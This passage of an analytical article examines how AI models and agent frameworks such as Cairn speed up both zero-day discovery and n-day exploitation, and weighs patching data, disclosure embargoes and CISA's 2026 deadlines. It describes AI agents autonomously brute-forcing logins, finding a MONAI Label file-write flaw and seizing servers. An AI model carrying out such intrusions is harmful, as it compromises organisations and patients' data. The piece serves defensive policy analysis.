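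On 8 September the attacker gave the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to gain command-line access. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026), they failed for nearly a day. They worked on one database server for about 16 hours, and they spent over six hours trying more than 30,000 username and password combinations. Then they turned to a server running MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical scans. Within about 11 minutes of starting to map its interface, they found a previously unknown flaw that let them write files outside the permitted folder. They used it in a later session to take full control of the server.

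This case is much stronger evidence of AI discovery than the other two because the record shows the agents searching, failing and succeeding. It is also a zero-day by any usual definition. The maintainers added a fix to the source code on 19 October, published an advisory in mid-November and released the repaired version on 22 November, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントが約11分で未知の脆弱性を発見・悪用、AWSが攻撃の実態を報告* (2026).

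But MONAI Label was an easy target. Its last release was in 2024, it doesn't require a login by default, and its flaw was of a long-familiar type, the same as the one in Anil Madhavapeddy's web library. The agents succeeded by moving on to weak software after failing against better-known targets. Amazon confirmed one compromised server and suspects a second.

There may be other cases. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, said in May that for every AI-found zero-day they could trace, there were probably many more. Hultquist's guess is plausible, since Amazon learned of this case only because the attacker left the control panel open, but one case isn't enough to estimate how many others there are.

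### A simple account of the risk

The calculation by Murray and colleagues multiplied attackers, attempts, the chance of success and damage. To separate n-day from zero-day skill, it helps to divide the attempts and successes further:

$$H = A \times F \times V \times s \times D$$

- $A$ is the number of capable attackers
- $F$ is the number of flaws each of them uses in a year
- $V$ is the number of organisations each breaks into with one flaw, which depends on how many have exposed machines
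- $s$ is the share of those break-ins that lead to serious harm
- $D$ is the average damage when they do

If we count the two PaperCut flaws as one and define serious harm as losing control of the whole Windows network, the campaign had $A = 1$, $F = 1$, $V = 395$ and $s \approx 0.03$, which gives the 12 organisations.

N-day skill mainly raises $A$ and $F$. A model that can turn an advisory into a working exploit lets people attack who couldn't write one themselves, and it lets existing attackers use flaws that weren't worth the effort before. Suppose ten groups each use two flaws a year, break into 100 organisations with each flaw, and do serious harm at 3% of them, causing $1 million of damage each time. The expected harm is $60 million a year. If 40 groups each use four flaws a year, it rises to $480 million.

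The second figure is probably too high, because the groups compete for the same victims. If each group independently breaks into 10% of the organisations exposed to a particular flaw, ten groups will together break into 65% of them, and 40 groups into 99%. Four times as many attackers therefore produce only about one and a half times as many victims, though an organisation with several intruders may suffer more than an organisation with one. $V$ should therefore be lower when more attackers use the same flaw.

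Using more flaws has a less obvious limit, since each new flaw can expose different organisations. Only a small share of published flaws have known attacks. Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each in Anthropic's test, and at that price many other flaws could become worth using. Many will still go unused because few machines are exposed to them or because the access they give isn't valuable. VulnCheck's figures for the first half of 2026 show only a modest rise in $F$, but they predate the PaperCut campaign and the release of that autumn's strongest models.

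The evidence that $A$ is rising is mostly anecdotal. Amazon was the fourth security company in about two months to catch attackers using Cairn. One earlier operator used Cairn with two other AI tools to compromise at least 27 companies and steal more than 600,000 payment card records. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that both state-backed groups and criminals are increasingly adopting such systems. Some of these attackers would surely have been active without AI.

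Zero-day skill lets attackers reach organisations that patch quickly. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program and 500 of them are slow to install patches. An n-day exploit can reach those 500, while a zero-day exploit can reach all 10,000 until there is a patch, including the banks and power companies that update on the first day. These well-defended organisations often have more to lose, so both $V$ and $D$ can rise.

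In practice, attackers often keep $V$ low on purpose. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and the exploit loses much of its value once the maker releases a patch. An attacker with one expensive zero-day may therefore save it for a few important victims. If a model could find new zero-days cheaply, attackers would have less reason to hold back, because they could replace each one they lost.

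Skill at exploiting a hardened target helps with both zero-days and n-days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW used AI to help build an exploit chain from three Chrome flaws in six days. The chain gave control over code running on Windows. Google has fixed all three flaws. An attacker with such a chain could target even users who update promptly until the fixes were released, and after that could still target users who hadn't installed them.

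### Which kind does more harm?

Leaked chats from the ransomware group BlackBasta, like Flashpoint's 80%, support the view that n-days drive most of the harm. The chats mention 65 flaws, 54 of which were already in catalogues of exploited flaws, so the group seems to have had little need for secret research. But the figure describes what its members discussed, and a flaw that began as a zero-day also counts as already known once it is in a catalogue.

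The best-known precedent is WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread through more than 200,000 Windows computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and forced English hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The exploit came from a set of tools, widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, that somebody had stolen and published in April. The agency had been able to use the flaw as a zero-day, but most of the visible damage happened after both the exploit and the patch were public.

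WannaCry also shows that n-days, like zero-days, can be catastrophic. A worm needs a flaw that is present on many machines, and an old flaw can easily be that widespread. Still, a worm with a zero-day could have infected the patched computers too.

The case for worrying more about zero-days is based on particular targets, such as the firewalls and remote-access gateways that stand between a company's network and the internet. Flashpoint counted 52 zero-days and 37 n-days that attackers used against such security and perimeter products in 2025, even though n-days make up most of its overall count. Google Cloud says spies choose these devices because the devices usually lack software that would detect an intruder.

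Criminals benefit from zero-days too. BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* says 56.4% of the ransomware-linked flaws in VulnCheck's 2025 data first became known through attacks. That figure doesn't show how many victims were attacked before the patch, since a ransomware gang may have started using the flaw months after somebody else revealed it.

On this evidence, n-days probably account for most break-ins through software flaws, although nobody has a reliable count of attacks. An organisation that leaves old flaws open has more reason to worry about a model's n-day skill than its zero-day skill. One that patches quickly is much less exposed to n-days, so most of its remaining risk from software flaws comes from zero-days. Governments and AI companies have to consider both kinds of organisation, and the worst cases could come from either.

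Some security professionals reply that both sides put too much weight on exploits, because writing one is only a single step in a campaign. The PaperCut records support this view. Blackpoint found a list of 291 failed targets, and on 60 of these the exploit had worked but the agents then couldn't create an administrator account. A Cloudflare web firewall stopped at least one attack. Some victims lost their whole network because they had never patched two Windows flaws from 2021, so attackers who got in through the PaperCut flaws could use these old n-days to go further. At DIVD, the attackers got in with zero-days, but divisions within the network limited how far they could go.

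Many attackers don't need an exploit. Mandiant (2026) found that exploits were still the most common way into its clients' networks in 2025, but phone calls in which attackers trick employees had risen to second. A model that writes better exploits may change little for a group that relies on such calls.

This objection is weaker when agents also carry out the later steps of an attack. In the PaperCut campaign, agents built the target lists, fixed their own tools and, at one American high school, went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes. A model that is good at these steps raises $s$, whether the attacker got in through a zero-day, an n-day or a stolen password.

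## What faster exploitation means for patching

A system's owner can install the patch for an n-day. A zero-day has no patch yet, so the owner can only make the flaw harder to reach, watch for intruders, limit how far they get, or switch the program off.

In October 2026, website owners faced both situations in quick succession because of two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites. The flaws let a stranger run commands on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation warned on 20 October that a patch was coming and released it the next day. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes the head of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. He saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and then millions. CISA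 told owners who couldn't update to take their servers offline, and said a web firewall might give some protection.

Despite the attempts, the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical*. It explained that an attacker had to adapt the exploit to each target's PHP version and surrounding software. This gave owners some time, but AI agents did similar repetitive work by themselves in the PaperCut campaign.

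### How long patching takes

The most quoted figure comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches (2026), which uses data from 2025. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* gives the main results for more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to fully patch a flaw was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38%.

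The credit-rating company Moody's reports a median patching time of 87 days for exploited flaws and 107 days for the rest (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, reports a median of only nine days (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

| Source | What it measures | Result |
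|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Detection of a flaw to its full repair | Median of 43 days |
| Moody's | Disclosure of an exploited flaw to its repair | Median of 87 days |
| Qualys | Detection to repair | Median of 9 days |
| Qualys | Share of flawed installations still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw | 35% |
| Windows Autopatch | Release of a patch to its arrival on company machines | 90% offered it by day 7, forced restart on day 11 |
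| Firefox | Fix in the public source code to its release | Median of 19 days |

Verizon's 43 days and Qualys's nine can both be right if Verizon counts flaws and Qualys counts machines. Suppose a company has 100 affected servers, patches half of them within nine days and patches the last on day 43. The median server waited nine days, but the company took 43 to fix the flaw fully. By the same logic, a company that has patched only 99 of the 100 doesn't count towards Verizon's 26%.

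Moody's figure is longer partly because it starts at disclosure, before many owners know their systems have the flaw. The Firefox figure covers an earlier stage, before users can install a patch.

Patching slowed in 2025 mainly because there was more to patch. According to *Security Stagflation*, an article from the Center for Internet Security, the median organisation in Verizon's data faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Abbasi reports that the number of installations with a flaw from CISA's catalogue rose from 295.8 million to 527.3 million in a year, while the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% to 35%. Owners therefore closed about 343 million within 28 days, up 59% from about 216 million the year before, but the total grew by 78%. Nearly all of this happened before AI models began producing flaw reports by the thousand.

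### What a head start is worth

An idealised example shows what owners lose when exploits arrive sooner. Suppose they patch half of the remaining machines every 43 days. After $t$ days, a share $2^{-t/43}$ is still open. If an exploit appears on day $T$, the average machine is exposed to it for

$$\int_T^\infty 2^{-t/43}\,dt = \frac{43}{\ln 2}\times 2^{-T/43} \text{ days}$$

The average includes machines that get the patch before the exploit exists, which count as zero.

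| Time to patch half the remaining machines | Exploit on day 0 | Exploit on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 43 days | 62 days | 38 days |
| 21.5 days | 31 days | 12 days |

It was once reasonable to assume that an exploit would appear 30 days after a patch. Xiao and colleagues note that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and that 16 of the 25 n-days in a 2020 Mandiant analysis took attackers a month or more to exploit. If the exploit now appears as soon as the patch is released, average exposure rises from 38 days to 62. Owners would have to patch half the remaining machines every 27 days or so, instead of every 43, to bring the average back to 38.

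The most important thing missing from this model is the machines that nobody ever patches. Under the model practically every machine is safe after a year, but Abbasi describes a "long tail" of 9%, or about 47 million installations, with no repair in prospect. Suppose 9% of machines never get the patch and the others follow the 43-day pattern. With an exploit on day 0, average exposure during the first year is then

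$$0.91 \times 62 + 0.09 \times 365 \approx 89 \text{ days}$$

Halving the patching time for everyone else only reduces this to 61 days. Nearly a tenth of the machines account for over half of the remaining exposure.

The curve also has the wrong shape, because owners fix the easy machines quickly and then slow down. If they patched half the remaining installations every 43 days, 64% would still be open on day 28, but Qualys found that only 35% were.

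Attackers also don't spread their attempts evenly over the exposed period. On the first day after the patch, 98% of machines are still unpatched if it takes 43 days to patch half of them, and 91% are unpatched even if it takes a week. An n-day exploited that day is nearly as hard to defend against as a zero-day, and most owners depend on whatever protection they already had.

### Every published fix creates an n-day

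When a defender finds an unknown flaw and the maintainer fixes it, the zero-day becomes an n-day. The 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 became n-days on every computer with an older version. Finding zero-days therefore adds to the patching load. Poireault notes that Microsoft broke its own record for security fixes in three monthly releases in a row.

Maintainers have long tried to make fixes harder to read by hiding them among unrelated changes. Louis Nyffenegger, founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argues that this no longer works because a language model can read long diffs without fatigue (PentesterLab, 2026). Within a few days in July, people built working exploits for flaws in WordPress and in Fastjson, a widely used Java library, before the finders had published their research. In the Fastjson case, people began looking for the flaw just because the finders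 had mentioned it publicly.

Nyffenegger wonders whether maintainers should instead present security fixes as routine clean-ups or speed improvements. This might fool a reader who relies on the developer's explanation, but it would be less likely to fool one who looks at the changed lines and sees a new check on an image's size. It would also remove the owner's reason to install the fix quickly.

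Keeping quiet about a flaw that nobody else has found can at first expose fewer machines than publishing a fix, but the risk grows with time. Suppose 10,000 machines run a program and 900 of them will never get a patch. Publishing a fix exposes those 900, while keeping quiet exposes all 10,000 if an attacker finds the flaw independently. If the chance of that is 6% a year, roughly the rediscovery rate in Ablon and Bogart's data, keeping quiet exposes 600 machines on average in the first year. After two years the chance is nearly 12%, and the average is nearly 1,200 machines.

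This example leaves out owners who patch late, and it assumes that attackers use every published flaw, though they use very few. It mainly shows that the answer depends on rediscovery, which now seems to be much more common. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a flaw in an online shop that let customers pay nothing. When the researcher Himanshu Anand reported it in April 2026, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. With that many reports, someone else may well have found the flaw and kept quiet.

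### Does mass discovery make software safer?

Mozilla has publicly argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. The argument for this needs four premises:

1. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and defenders can find most of them before attackers do.
2. Maintainers fix flaws faster than developers add new ones.
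3. Owners install the fixes.
4. A fixed flaw stays fixed.

If all four hold, attackers run out of zero-days, and n-days work on fewer and fewer machines.

The first premise is plausible but unproven. In 1998 the security engineer Niels Provos added code to the operating system OpenBSD with an error that could crash the whole machine. The error went unnoticed until Mythos Preview found it 27 years later. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) reports that he found it again with cheaper models, including one with downloadable weights, and that such a search costs tens to low hundreds of dollars. This is weaker evidence than the original discovery because he knew the error was there, but it suggests that both defenders and attackers can afford thorough searches.

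Defenders get the strongest models first. Poireault cites an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that models with downloadable weights are four to seven months behind in cyber ability. A maintainer therefore has roughly that long before anyone can run a comparable search without a company's permission or safeguards.

The second premise is more doubtful, because maintainers aren't keeping up with the reports. On 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 findings as fixed and 4,866 as reported to maintainers but not fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Patrick Garrity points out in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in the eight weeks before that date, while Anthropic's total of candidate flaws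 grew by almost 12,000.

The figure of 217 is too low, however. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis on a German AI site, compares it with the 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard, which counts every released fix whether or not the maintainer answered the report. By that count, maintainers have fixed 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. In May they had fixed 75 of 530 serious ones, or 14%, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different severities, but fixes seem to have grown almost as fast as reports.

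Some of the backlog is new. More than 4,600 of the ledger's 7,349 entries appeared after early September, so many maintainers have had less than two months to act on them. The quality of the reports probably matters too. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. KIberblick's publisher runs a small scanning project that checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Both projects averaged about eight reports per program, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain the difference in fix rates. The publisher has an obvious interest in this comparison, and its reports may be older than Anthropic's.

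The ledger also covers only open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers, so it leaves out fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own programs. Serious flaws found by Mythos took about two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May figures, but some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The reply to the backlog is that the 629 fixes are permanent, and a slow maintainer still reduces the number of flaws as long as developers add fewer than the maintainer removes. Suppose developers add $a$ flaws a year, and maintainers each year fix a share $r$ of those present. The number of flaws then settles at

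$$N = \frac{a}{r}$$

If a program gains 100 new flaws a year and 20% of its existing flaws are fixed each year, the total levels off at 500. If AI triples the share fixed to 60%, the total levels off at 167, but it never reaches zero while developers keep adding flaws. AI may also raise $a$, the number of new flaws a year. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2026) summarises an article by Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cyber adviser, which lists AI-assisted programming among the growing risks.

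The third premise fails for the machines in Abbasi's long tail, and it is especially doubtful for code inside other products. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the library's maintainers have fixed the flaw. But a device stays vulnerable until its maker includes the fixed library in an update and somebody installs it. Anthropic warns that its count of patched flaws doesn't show how widely people have installed the patches.

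The fourth premise is the most likely to hold, although a careless fix can introduce a new vulnerability, as one of the Dirty Frag fixes apparently did in Linux. The premises fit Firefox fairly well, because its developers have the staff to fix what the models find and the browser updates itself. They fit an old router badly, because mass discovery there leads to flaws being published while the routers themselves stay unpatched.

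### What each response can do

Most proposed responses help mainly against one kind of flaw.

| Response | Against a zero-day | Against an n-day |
|---|---|---|
| Faster releases | Owners get the fix sooner | Little direct effect |
| Automatic updates | No effect until a fix exists | Far fewer machines stay open |
| Shorter embargoes | Help if attackers already know the flaw, harm if they don't | The race to patch starts sooner |
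| AI-written patches | Maintainers produce the fix sooner | Owners have more fixes to install |
| Ranking by likelihood of attack | No effect | Owners install the urgent fixes first |
| Memory-safe languages | Prevent many flaws from arising | Prevent the same flaws |
| Isolation | Limits the damage | Limits the damage, even on machines nobody can patch |

Faster releases matter most for open-source programs, where attackers can read a fix before users can install it. In Xiao and colleagues' Firefox test, Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before the release that included the fix. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes arrive evenly through the week and go straight into the next release, the average wait falls to three or four days. That leaves a slow attacker far fewer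 opportunities, but an attacker who needs only an hour would still usually have time.

Automatic updates shorten the later part of the delay. runZero, a security company, quotes Verizon's finding that organisations at their best fix only 30–40% of instances of exploited flaws in the first week after detection. Verizon suggests that this may be the limit on how fast organisations can patch. Windows Autopatch offers a patch to 90% of enrolled machines in the same time, so the limit seems to apply to processes in which people approve each step. Even so, Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before Autopatch had updated any machines. Updating every machine at once would be quicker, but rollouts are staged because a faulty patch can break machines. An emergency patch may also be incomplete, as PaperCut's first two were.

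Anand argues for shorter embargoes because the traditional 90 days rested on four assumptions that no longer hold: the finder is probably alone, any other finder will be slow, the maker has a comfortable head start, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit. With a language model's help, he took 30 minutes to build an exploit from patches for React, a popular web framework. He wants makers to start fixing a critical flaw as soon as the report arrives, and researchers to press for earlier publication.

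A shorter embargo doesn't make anyone write a patch faster, though. It makes sense for flaws that others have probably found and that the maintainer can fix quickly, but not if the maintainer has 40 other reports waiting. As a compromise, the curl project has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, with no embargo, but still handles serious ones privately, according to KIberblick.

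AI-written patches address maintainers' shortage of time more directly. Companies using Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans their code and proposes repairs, patched 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, according to HotHardware. Open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 serious flaws by about the same date, surely in part because a volunteer has to judge a stranger's report, while a company can approve changes to its own code. The proposed repairs still need review, as the harmful change recommended to curl's developers showed.

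Hathaway calls for sustained investment in automated repair and for large-scale coordination of patching. Automated repair adds to the need for coordination, because each patch that AI helps to write is another one for owners to install.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent the kind of error in the photo viewer, so there is no such bug to exploit or patch. But they don't prevent a missing permission check, and rewriting old programs takes many years. Provos expects hardware to help sooner. Some recent phones can tag each block of memory and stop a program that writes outside the block it was given. The viewer's overflow would then usually cause a crash instead of giving an attacker control, and this protection can spread to a whole fleet as people replace their phones.

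### Ranking flaws, and the new deadlines

Attackers use so few published flaws that owners can save a great deal of work by patching those first, but they have to predict which ones attackers will use. Microsoft rates how likely flaws are to be exploited, but Mythos Preview fully exploited a Windows flaw rated "unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratings reflect what human researchers can do and may need to change.

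Ranking can still be useful despite one such exploit. Attackers need a reason to exploit a flaw as well as the ability, and VulnCheck has found attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits Anthropic with finding. But a ranking based on past attacks partly reflects how few people could write exploits at the time. If exploits become easier to produce, attackers may start using flaws that were previously safe to ignore.

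On 10 June 2026, CISA changed how it ranks flaws for patching by issuing Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026). The directive updates two earlier orders to civilian federal agencies and cites AI as one reason for urgency. An agency must check whether each flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whether outsiders can reach the machine from a public network, whether an attacker can automate the attack, and whether a successful attack would give total or partial control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists every combination of answers, which can be condensed as follows.

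| Publicly reachable | Automatable | Control | Deadline if not in the catalogue | Deadline if in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
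| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | No | Either | Next major upgrade | 14 days |

The top row is a sensible response to faster exploitation because the three-day limit applies before anyone has seen an attack. The bottom row is just as important because it helps make that limit achievable. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency CISA studied, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue's section at CISA, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

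Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to comply with the timelines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for matching rules on its providers. In October, CISA gave agencies three days to fix the PHP flaws, counted from the 26th, when it added them to the catalogue, so the deadline came eight days after the patch.

The directive does little against zero-days. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that the guidance doesn't address flaws without a patch. Only the check for intruders can help, because it can reveal an attack that came before the fix. In MeriTalk's report on the PHP flaws, Travis Rosiek of the data-security company Rubrik warns that fixing a flaw "does not remove an attacker" who is already inside.

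### Who keeps the advantage?

Nyffenegger thinks defenders have the advantage, even though he expects attackers to read every fix. Defenders can use the same models to check reports and write patches, and they can improve their code every week. An exploit that relies on a chain of flaws stops working when a defender repairs one of them, so the attacker may have to start again. The attacker must also find owners who haven't updated. We would add that one repair protects every updated machine, while the attacker has to break into each victim separately.

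Provos thinks defenders can't beat attackers by patching faster. He assumes that attackers have equally good tools, and argues that spending more money turns up more flaws but doesn't get patches installed faster. He proposes limiting what an attacker can do after exploiting any flaw. For example, a server that can't open connections to the outside world can't download an intruder's next tool, and a machine that runs only approved programs won't run an unfamiliar one. Because these measures don't depend on knowing the flaw, they work against both zero-days and n-days.

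By Provos's own analysis of public breach reports, three such controls would have hindered about 65% of the incidents. One of the three is a physical login key, which stops password theft but doesn't protect against software flaws, so the three controls could hinder a quite different share of exploit-based attacks. Isolation also has to withstand capable attackers. The divisions within the Zero Energy network didn't stop either Astra model, though nobody was responding to the alarms.

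The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they fit different owners. A browser maker that controls both the code and the updates can find a flaw, fix it and reach most of its users within days. Attackers can then no longer use that flaw against those users, and better models speed up this process. A hospital that may update a scanner only twice a year gains nothing from a fix until the next update, and in the meantime attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Keeping the scanner off the public network helps the hospital more than any increase in how quickly the maker writes patches.
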